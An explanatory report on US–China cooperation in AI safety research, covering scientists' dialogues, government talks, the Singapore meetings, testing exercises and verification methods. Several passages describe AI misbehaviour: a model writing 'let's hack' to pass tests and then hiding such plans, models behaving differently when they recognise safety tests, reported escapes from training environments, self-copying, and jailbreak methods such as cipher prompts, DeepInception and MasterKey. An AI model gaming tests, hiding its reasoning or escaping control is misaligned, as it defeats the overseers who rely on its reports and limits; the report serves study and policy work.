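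Chinese contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, who is one of its writers, and Yao and Zhang, who are among its advisers. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one representative to a panel for the report. The experts writing the report had full control over its content, so no government could veto a finding.

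An IDAIS statement recommends policies, whereas the report reviews published research. A scientist in Beijing who could not publicly support a legal limit on new models might still help write a chapter on how well safety tests work. Contributors may also have to agree with foreign colleagues on what an experiment shows, which is closer to joint research than signing a statement is. But people in several countries can contribute to a chapter without working closely together, and the report adds no new experiments.

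### The governments' own talks

In November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that AI might cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on research into the risks. China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials complained about China's misuse of AI and Chinese officials about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

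That November the countries' presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the two governments held no second round of talks before the US administration changed in January 2025. They did not agree to resume talks until the Beijing summit in May 2026. Three of the five IDAIS meetings took place during this two-year gap. Perhaps the clearest advantage of unofficial (Track II) dialogues is that they can continue when governments aren't talking.

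Progress sped up after the Beijing summit. In September 2026, officials discussed AI during trade talks, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. A few days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next meeting would be held by November.

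Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what the countries would have to tell each other. If an AI agent at a Chinese company broke into an American hospital's computers without being told to, a quick message from Beijing might stop Washington from treating the break-in as an attack by the Chinese government. But the message might come too late if officials had to decide during the crisis whether the case was serious enough to report.

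On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue would also cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the item on the official agenda closest to safety researchers' own work.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

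Bessent gave two versions of this agreement, one covering "any military decisions" and the other only major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A drone that chooses its own target would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

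There seems to be no public account of what the countries have shared about testing models, or of a separate meeting of the new dialogue by the November deadline. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of the announced agreements funds joint research or makes travel easier for researchers. Bessent, who has led much of the work on the American side, also called for the United States to keep its lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Washington tightened its rules on AI chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Still, a university lawyer might worry less about a joint project on testing models if the two governments were openly discussing the same subject.

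### Whether the scientists influenced officials

Zhang has said that many governments, including China's, used IDAIS statements when writing policies and regulations. FAR.AI quotes this in its announcement of the Venice statement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. Zhang knows senior people in China and may be right, but is also a founder of IDAIS. In the quotation, Zhang doesn't name a policy that changed.

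The scientists' access to Chinese officials is better documented. They met senior officials in Beijing and Shanghai, and IDAIS reports that those in Beijing responded enthusiastically. Two people from CAICT, a Chinese government think tank that runs its own AI safety evaluations, signed the Shanghai statement. They could use what they heard there to design a test that Chinese companies then have to consider. No signatory listed for the first four meetings gave a US government affiliation, and the records describe no similar visit to officials in Washington. If IDAIS has influenced either government, it is more likely to be China's.

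The incident channel of September 2026 resembles part of the Venice statement, which called for incident reporting and emergency plans. But officials also had an older model, the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Berkowitz reports that people have compared the new channel to a "red telephone", the popular name for that hotline, though the hotline carried typed messages.

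Similar ideas reach China's leaders in other ways. In April 2025, the scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on AI. That July, according to Concordia AI, Zheng warned that people could lose control of systems that improve themselves. Zheng did not sign any of the first four IDAIS statements. If officials later adopt a rule on self-improving AI, it will be hard to tell whose warning persuaded them.

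The evidence would be much stronger if a draft regulation had borrowed a statement's wording or an official had described how a meeting changed a decision, but no such regulation or account seems to have appeared. That isn't surprising, since only three years have passed and officials seldom explain where they got an idea. Noema compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, at which Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. Historians traced much of what those meetings achieved from archives and memoirs that became available decades later.

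### The sceptics' case

The statements from the first four meetings share many signatories, with 106 signatures from 58 people. At least six people signed all four, and 21 of the 32 who signed in Shanghai had signed before. Yao, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Brian Tse of Concordia AI also signed the *Statement on biosecurity risks*, an appeal published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Taken together, the joint statements may therefore suggest wider agreement than exists. The organisers also choose whom to invite, and people who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to attend.

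Repeated meetings have a purpose, though, because a scientist is more likely to admit a failed safety test to someone they have met four times than to a stranger. The group has also grown and become more balanced. Four of the 19 signatories in 2023 worked in mainland China, compared with 15 of the 32 who signed the Shanghai statement. Eight of those 15 had not signed an IDAIS statement before. Few signatories are students, although Chen Xin, a doctoral student in Zurich, signed three of the four statements. Most of the others already had senior jobs and many foreign contacts.

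A more serious problem is that the statements bind nobody. Scientists drew a red line in Beijing against AI systems copying themselves. When Pan's team reported months later, in 2024, that AI systems could do this, no rule required a developer to respond. Zhang Peng, the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, signed the Beijing statement, and two months later Zhipu signed international safety commitments in Seoul. This is weak evidence that the statement influenced Zhipu, because OpenAI and Google also signed in Seoul, and nobody from either company had signed in Beijing.

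Some participants in these discussions want stronger measures. Dong, of Tsinghua, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that trust should depend on ways to make deception harder and more costly, not on goodwill. Dong wants scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to work out how outsiders could check a system without seeing its internal parameters or a company's secrets, which scientists can start on without a treaty.

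Participants may also be unable to say what they think. A former Chinese vice minister is unlikely to criticise Beijing at an international meeting, and an employee of an American AI company may avoid criticising the company. Some Chinese state-linked media add to the pressure by treating safety talks with suspicion. A statement may therefore omit a topic, such as hacking by governments, because someone could not safely discuss it. But a participant who can't criticise a government may still be able to explain its concerns in private and take a message home. The Chinese signatories of the London statement also agreed that current safeguards are "far from adequate", which applies to Chinese companies as much as to American ones.

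Most of what the public knows about these meetings comes from people who run or attend them. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) called such events a promising way to reduce large risks from AI and gave advice on running them well. They drew partly on their own experience, and Heide now runs the Safe AI Forum. Organisers know things that outsiders can't, but they also have an interest in believing that their meetings work. An independent researcher could interview participants a year after a meeting and ask whom they had contacted since, what they had written together and which officials they had briefed.

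Such interviews could also show whether American blacklists affect who attends. Three leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the head of Zhipu signed the Beijing statement, and people from both organisations signed in Venice. The United States put both on its Entity List in early 2025, and nobody from either signed in Shanghai that July. The listing does not stop Americans from meeting their staff, however, and the reason may be that the Shanghai hosts invited more local researchers.

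## Hong Kong, Singapore and other meeting places

Singapore hosted two large meetings of Chinese and Western AI safety researchers, in 2025 and 2026. The meetings produced a shared research agenda but no known joint experiments. Researchers at universities in Singapore and Hong Kong write technical safety papers with partners in both China and the West. Hong Kong has closer ties to mainland laboratories than Singapore does, but since 2020 the United States has treated it as part of China for export control.

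### What makes a place useful

A good meeting place must be easy for both sides to enter. Since February 2024, Chinese citizens have been able to visit Singapore for up to 30 days without a visa, and Americans don't need one either. Most Western visitors can enter Hong Kong without a visa, but mainland residents need a travel permit from the mainland authorities. Easy entry doesn't help engineers who need Chinese approval for every trip abroad.

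Joint experiments also need money for computing, and local researchers who can continue the work after the visitors go home. Singapore put S$50 million into the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in 2022 and made it the country's AI safety institute two years later.

US export rules treat Singapore as a separate destination from China, although advanced chips have needed a licence since November 2026. American models are also easier to access in Singapore. OpenAI tightened its block on developers in mainland China and Hong Kong in July 2024, but *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies have confirmed that they supply the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

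### The Singapore Consensus of 2025

On 26 April 2025, Singapore's government brought together more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries. The ICLR conference was in the city that week, which probably made the meeting easier to attend. Two months earlier, the United States and Britain had refused to sign the declaration at an AI summit in Paris. Max Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that the Paris summit had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

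A planning committee of eight wrote a draft before the meeting. Two members, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, were from Tsinghua, and the others were from Berkeley, MIT, NTU and the Mila institute in Montreal. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report and on research agendas from companies, universities and government institutes. Participants then commented in writing and in person over several rounds. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) published the result as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

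Fifteen of the listed participants worked at mainland Chinese organisations: eight at Tsinghua, two each at Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, and one at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). The United States had put BAAI on its Entity List a month earlier. No Chinese AI company had anyone on the participant list, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all did. Other Western participants came from Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Britain's AI Security Institute.

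The agenda divides technical safety research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** means working out how likely and how serious a harm is. In an "uplift study", for example, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without an AI system's help. The agenda also calls for secure tests in which the tester can't see the model's parameters and the developer can't see the questions.
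- **Development** means specifying what a system should do, building it and checking that it meets the specification. In one case, a system wrote "let's hack" and found ways to pass programming tests without solving the problems. When its developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to hide them.
- **Control** means monitoring a system after release and intervening if something goes wrong.

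The areas overlap. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons belongs to development if it counts as part of the system, but to control if only the language model does.

Song and colleagues left out policy, which made agreement easier. The participants also contributed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

### The 2026 edition

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the Singapore government body responsible for AI governance, held a second meeting on 18–19 May 2026. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, and Concordia AI supported the meeting, according to *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out the updated agenda.

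Chinese organisations had a larger part in the second edition:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Committee members from mainland organisations | 2 of 8 | 5 of 14 |
| Writing coordinators from mainland organisations | 0 of 5 | 2 of 7 |
| Chinese companies with a listed contributor | 0 | 5 |

The five companies were Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and the security firm RealAI. Huawei is on the Entity List. Some contributors may work in their companies' Singapore offices, so the contributor list doesn't show how many engineers travelled from China.

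The new edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because efforts to prevent misuse had not stopped a sharp rise in incidents. This area covers preparing hospitals, power grids and other services for attacks and failures. A companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. The companion report refers to rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union.

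The agenda also combines Chinese and Western findings. For example, it cites both a British company's tests of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and a Fudan University study of "evaluation faking" on the problem that some models behave differently when they recognise a safety test. A researcher who reads only English-language company reports might otherwise miss the Fudan study.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, says that one aim of the original agenda was to "spur international research collaboration". There seems to be no public list of joint projects that began because of either meeting.

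### Testing exercises

Singapore's safety institute belongs to an international network of ten government bodies that test AI. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member.

The network's third joint exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity, according to *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Neither China nor the United States was among the nine participants listed.

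In Singapore's part, the testers gave two AI models tasks and imitation tools in nine languages, including Mandarin. In one task, an agent had to post messages from a file, one of which contained a password. A safe agent would leave out the password or ask the user what to do. Two other models judged each agent's actions, and human reviewers checked the results.

Chinese researchers influenced the exercise without taking part. Thirty-one of the 158 tasks came from Agent-SafetyBench, a set of tests by Huang Minlie's group at Tsinghua. Huang attended the 2025 Singapore meeting, but the testers could have downloaded the tasks without contacting him.

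Singapore has included Chinese organisations in its exercises. BAAI was the Chinese partner in a late-2024 contest to find cultural bias in language models, according to IMDA. Experts from nine countries first described the stereotypes that mattered in their cultures, then tried to draw them out of four models, including Claude and Meta's Llama. In half a day they found 1,335 examples, 86% of which took only a single message. This was practical joint research, but on everyday bias rather than catastrophic risk.

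Concordia AI replaced BAAI as the Chinese partner in the next contest, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). The American listing may have contributed to the change, but Japan's partner was also different. The French and South Korean safety institutes sent observers, so Concordia could meet members of the network that China has not joined.

Singapore also helps companies compare Chinese and American rules. *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* (Yew, 2026) reported that Singapore's IMDA and CAICT, a Chinese government think tank, finished matching their AI governance frameworks in November 2026. Singapore had already matched its testing framework with an American one.

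### Hong Kong's research and legal status

Hong Kong's universities have safety research ties with both the mainland and the West:

- In 2023, researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, its sister university in Shenzhen and Tencent showed that GPT-4 would often answer dangerous questions written in a cipher. Its safety training had not carried over well from ordinary language.
- The same year, Hong Kong Baptist University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the University of Sydney published DeepInception. This attack asks a chatbot for a story within a story, several layers deep, until one of the characters gives the forbidden advice.
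- In 2024, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor in Houston, argued that letting AI systems own property and make contracts would give them less reason to fight people.

Hong Kong researchers can apply for joint grants with partners on the mainland and in several European countries. But no Hong Kong university appears among the affiliations listed for either Singapore meeting. Mainland institutions sent their own people, so they didn't need Hong Kong to represent them.

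A 1992 law let the United States treat Hong Kong differently from the rest of China as long as the city was sufficiently autonomous. In July 2020, after Beijing imposed a national security law there, President Trump decided that Hong Kong was no longer autonomous enough. His order, published in the Federal Register as *The President's Executive Order on Hong Kong Normalization* (2020), also moved to end the Fulbright academic exchange with China and Hong Kong.

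That December, the Commerce Department stopped treating Hong Kong as a separate destination for exports. *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020) argued that the city's loss of autonomy raised the risk that sensitive American technology sent there would be diverted. Hong Kong had already lost several licence exceptions, including for controlled technology shown to Hong Kong people in the United States, according to Williams Mullen's *The New US Rules for Export Trade with Hong Kong*.

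These changes did not put Hong Kong's universities on the Entity List, so an American can work with them under the same rules as with an unlisted mainland university.

### London, Switzerland, the Gulf and Australia

Other places have different advantages:

| Place | Entry for mainland Chinese citizens | Main advantage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| London and Oxford | Visa, and often a security certificate for research | Large safety research community | Britain's own security checks |
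| Switzerland | Visa | Official talks and experienced mediators | University screening of some applicants |
| United Arab Emirates | No visa for 30 days | Money and a specialised AI university | American pressure to cut Chinese ties |
| Australia | Visa | Strong university links with China | Controls on sharing sensitive technology |

London and Oxford probably offer the best mix of meetings and research. IDAIS has met in both areas, and visiting scientists can work with people at Oxford or Britain's safety institute. Switzerland is better suited to diplomacy. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024, and two Geneva organisations working on international dialogue and governance took part in the 2026 Singapore meeting. ETH Zurich, a leading technical university, tightened its security screening of applicants from China and some other countries in 2024.

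The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi has the money to hire Chinese and Western researchers. Its researchers worked with colleagues in Melbourne on Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 requests that a chatbot should refuse, and later helped produce a Chinese version. But American influence is strong there too. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi company G42 in 2024, G42 gave up its Chinese investments and began removing Chinese equipment.

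Australia belongs to the testing network and contributed researchers to an earlier multilingual exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A 2024 law requires a permit to share some sensitive technology with most foreigners inside Australia, but it exempts fundamental research.

### Pressure from Washington and Beijing

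Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that the country wanted to stay open to technology from both the United States and China. That is becoming harder. Experts told CNA that the new American restrictions could damage the region's reputation as well as its AI plans (*US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, 2026). If Washington also stopped American companies from supplying the Singapore units of Chinese firms, safety researchers in those units could lose access to American models.

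China has invited Singapore to join its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, while the United States leads a rival AI coalition called Pax Silica. Singapore's digital minister said the government would weigh the Chinese invitation alongside its other international ties, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026).

Beijing has also shown that it can still act against a Chinese AI company that has moved to Singapore. According to Fortune (2026), Manus moved its office from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025, Meta announced that December that it was buying the company, and China barred Manus's two co-founders from leaving the country in March 2026. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reported that the founders were based in Singapore when officials summoned them to Beijing.

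China blocked Manus's sale to Meta in April. Meta cut Manus staff off from its internal data in June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). By August, Manus was preparing to operate independently again.

On 1 July 2026, China began supervising companies' foreign investments from start to finish and linked this supervision to national security. Advisers interviewed for *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) expected AI companies to seek more approvals but not to abandon Singapore. A Chinese safety company that wanted to open a laboratory there might face the same delays. The rules don't apply to a researcher who takes a job at a Singapore university, but the Manus founders' experience could make that researcher nervous about visiting home.

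### Meetings and research

The strongest evidence that Singapore produces research comes from its universities. In 2024, a team from NTU, Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, the University of New South Wales and Virginia Tech presented MasterKey, a way to find weaknesses in chatbots. Measuring chatbots' response times helped the researchers work out how hidden safety filters operated. They then trained a language model to write new attacks, about 22% of which succeeded, compared with 7% for existing prompts.

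Five of MasterKey's nine authors worked at NTU, so the project had a permanent base. The government's meetings last a day or two, and their participants then return to employers with different priorities and rules. Universities in Singapore and Hong Kong therefore produce some joint research, while the large international meetings mainly help researchers agree on what to study.

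## Which safety research rivals could share, and at what risk

Rivals can probably work together most safely on ways of checking that a country keeps to an AI agreement and on common procedures for handling AI risks. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon are riskier to share, because a good test contains some of the knowledge it is meant to guard. The dispute over cooperation is mostly about unpublished methods and access to secret systems, and few joint papers involve either.

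### Four risks and four kinds of research

Bucknall and colleagues name four ways in which joint safety research with a rival could backfire:

- It could make AI systems more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could expose secrets about something other than AI, such as weak points in a country's computer networks.
- It could give the partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

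They then rate four kinds of research against these risks:

| Research area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Exposed secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
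| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means confirming a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. The developer already knows the answer, so the check rarely teaches anyone how to build a better model. Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident, and mostly record what both sides already know. They carry some political risk, because governments and companies have used international standards to promote their own interests.

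Infrastructure covers shared software and computers for safety research. A chip cluster that two countries buy for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model, though each partner might notice what the other was doing with it. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves.

The ratings are the team's judgements and cover only the risks, so a low rating doesn't mean that a project is worth doing. The team doesn't rate alignment training or interpretability as separate areas, though both are large parts of safety research. A university reviewing a joint project on how to train honest models would therefore have to assess the four risks itself.

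### Example: checking a data centre

If the United States and China agreed to use certain large data centres only to run existing models, not to train new ones, each country would want to check the other's data centres without revealing its own models or chip designs.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of inspecting every chip. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a piece of data. The same data always give the same code, but nobody can practically work out the data from the code. In a simple version, the inspectors keep the fingerprints and the operator keeps the data. The inspectors later ask for the data matching a random sample of fingerprints, and an operator who has altered those records can't produce data that match.

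This method looks fairly safe when judged against the four risks. Recording traffic does not make anyone's models more capable or help a rival catch up. It could expose some secrets, because the amount of traffic shows how busy the data centre is, and the people who install the equipment may see the centre's security systems. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The treaty allowed only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, and the country being observed could inspect the aircraft first. An AI agreement could similarly limit what the equipment can record.

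The remaining risk is that engineers who help design the recorder could hide a backdoor that lets their own country fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

The fingerprinting method can't find secret data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis for its claim that outsiders can detect a facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips. It also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what would happen if one caught the other cheating. On-site inspections are possible now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but they take a lot of labour and can't run continuously.

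Another method checks where a chip is by timing its replies to trusted servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 200 km away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as new but not invasive, and suggests that using such checks to enforce export controls would be useful practice for later AI agreements.

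This could put off Chinese researchers, because they would be helping to build a tool that Americans would first use to keep chips out of China. The framework leaves out political drawbacks like this one.

### Example: testing for help with biological weapons

Suppose teams in Boston and Shanghai want to know whether a new model would help a non-expert make a dangerous virus. They give 40 volunteers the model and another 40 only the internet, and ask everyone to do a harmless laboratory task that resembles a difficult step in the real process. If 12 people succeed with the model and four without it, the model has raised the success rate from 10% to 30%.

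The teams need to know which steps most people fail at when they try to make a weapon in order to choose the task, and they need the right answers to grade it. Someone who obtained both would know what to learn first. A government laboratory may also have secret knowledge of this kind, which is why Bucknall and colleagues rate the exposure of secrets as a moderate risk for evaluations.

The test could also help someone who wants to build a dangerous model, by showing whether each new version is better at the task. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly argues that a test of a model's hacking skills could be used to train a model in those skills.

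Testers also need to get the best performance from a model, and the techniques they use can improve models in general. Telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models.

The teams could still share how many volunteers they need, how to choose the comparison group and how to count cases where the model refuses to answer. They could use the same testing software with different questions, or a secure system that keeps each side's questions private. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the two countries exchange the best ways of testing models for help with biological or chemical weapons. Exchanging study designs is reasonable, but exchanging the actual questions and answers is much riskier. A rule that allowed or banned all joint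 work on evaluations would therefore either permit the riskier exchange or block the reasonable one.

### What American and Chinese policy documents have in common

A subject can be safe to share and still interest only one side. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents on AI policy, which they collected in April 2024 from governments, companies and legal scholars. They sorted 430 passages by topic and judged how far the two countries agreed:

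| Agreement | Risks | Ways of managing them |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems; too little information for users | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and others |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; unexplained decisions | Testing; outside audits; licensing; watermarks |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; legal liability |

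Agreement is strongest on fairly uncontroversial aims and weak on limits to computing power, which a data-centre check would help enforce. The two governments may therefore have little to verify yet, even if verification research is relatively safe to share.

It could still make sense to start work on verification early. Bucknall and colleagues write that the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to check nuclear tests, helped later arms control agreements. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that detailed verification plans can make discussions about AI agreements more concrete.

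The documents also differ in a way that could confuse a joint project on biological or chemical weapons. In the American ones, the question is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with the internet. A benchmark from a Chinese government think tank instead classed hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model that refuses to name a poison could pass the Chinese test but still fail an American one because it helps someone fix a failed experiment. The two sides would need to agree on what to test for before comparing scores.

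Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that governments discuss dangerous capabilities and how to keep them from terrorists and criminals, while standards bodies deal with ordinary product safety. They suggest that unofficial dialogues take up newer ideas, such as using AI to evaluate other AI systems. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes one low-risk exchange, in which researchers from the Safe AI Forum and Fudan University compared their countries' rules for advanced AI in March 2026.

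The study is partly out of date because 161 of its 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from an executive order by President Biden that the Trump administration has since rescinded. The study also left out international declarations and found only limited Chinese concern about AI escaping human control.

MIRI, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, collected statements by Chinese leaders and scientists in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In 2023, for instance, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI chose statements that show willingness to cooperate, and many were for foreign audiences, so China's domestic rules are a better guide to what its developers have to do.

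### Whether safety methods help a competitor

Supporters of sharing argue that a safer model in one country protects people in others. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, later acted outside the limits of a safety test. Chinese and American companies therefore have a similar problem, and a model that escapes in one country could attack computers in the other.

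The best-known precedent is the permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, when the devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

But American officials decided not to share the technology with Pakistan. RAND reports that they feared Pakistan would feel safe enough to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness. Opponents of sharing AI safety methods similarly worry that if China's military trusted its AI systems more, it might use them in more dangerous situations while they were still unreliable.

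Many AI safety methods also improve AI products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but also to follow instructions or repeat Communist Party ideology. RAND says interpretability research has in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs, which particularly help developers who can't buy enough advanced chips.

These are good reasons to keep some company methods secret, but they don't justify avoiding published ones. The alignment group at Peking University presented its own version of training from human feedback in 2024, so an American who refuses to write a paper with the group about that method keeps nothing from China. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most American technical secrets eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter. That argument applies much less to published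 methods than to those only one company knows.

RAND recommends discussing less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting. The United States might also learn more from these discussions. In early 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, so Chinese officials had practical experience that Americans lacked.

### Partners and their governments

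Opponents also argue that Americans can't treat a Chinese scientist as independent of the state, given the joint papers with defence-linked authors and the pressure Beijing can put on its citizens.

The risk of working together depends on what the partner can see. China's military can read the 2025 study of agents that become less safe as they learn, but it could have done so just as easily if the study's one Princeton author had not taken part. A Chinese engineer who helps install monitoring equipment in an American data centre poses a greater risk, because the engineer could discover a weakness in the building's security that would be valuable to a government. Chinese officials would have the same reason to worry about an American engineer in a Shanghai data centre.

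Supporters reply that contact shows each side what the other fears. The benchmark that grouped chemicals with pornography is an example, since a short conversation with its designers could prevent a misunderstanding. RAND concludes that earlier contact between experts helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate on nuclear safety, and that a lack of it hindered similar work with China and Pakistan. Participants can't always speak freely, so each side should still compare what it hears with published rules and experiments.

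### Whether cooperation provides cover

Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, sets out the argument that China could use long negotiations to look responsible while it changes nothing. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, gives two discouraging examples:

- In 2015, the countries agreed not to steal trade secrets through hacking for commercial advantage. The agreement depended on a government's "intent", which neither side trusted the other to judge, and it soon failed.
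- In 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line. The Chinese military did not connect the call.

These cases are strong evidence against relying on promises or a hotline alone, but weaker evidence against joint research, because whether a test for deception works doesn't depend on any government's intentions, and other scientists can repeat it. A company can still use joint research to look somewhat more careful than it is, by publicising one safety paper and ignoring its findings, so outsiders should judge the company by how it tests and releases its models.

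Kimmel also doubts the comparison with Cold War arms control. China seems to be trying to match American nuclear forces before negotiating limits, and it may do the same with AI.

### The Chinese objection

Some Chinese critics think the United States uses safety to hold China back. Kimmel cites a state media article that accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a "geopolitical blockade". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports cooperation but says China would not accept risk assessments or technology reviews that the United States defined alone. Cai also warns against using AI security to justify limits on open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

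The plan to test verification on chip exports gives this suspicion some support. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) does too, because it argues that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal on the pace of AI development. Salib wants a mutual deal and accepts that China will not agree to stay in second place permanently, but a Chinese official could still see the threat as proof that safety and economic pressure go together.

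Designing the work together would answer part of this objection, especially for verification, because a country has little reason to trust a measuring device its rival designed alone.

### Proposals that do not require trust

Several proposals in 2026 tried to avoid the problem by calling for more limited cooperation. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, argues that the United States can cooperate without having to trust China, share its best models or slow down. Both countries would benefit from containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and other countries. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing likewise calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic, and suggests technical exchanges on safety tests, as well as exercises in which the two sides work through the same hypothetical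 crisis, together or separately.

Other Tsinghua scholars focus on emergencies. Sun Chenghao wants each government to name the departments responsible and the incidents it must report, while Zhou Bo wants clear conditions for making contact, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Clear conditions would save time in a crisis, but either government could still refuse to communicate.

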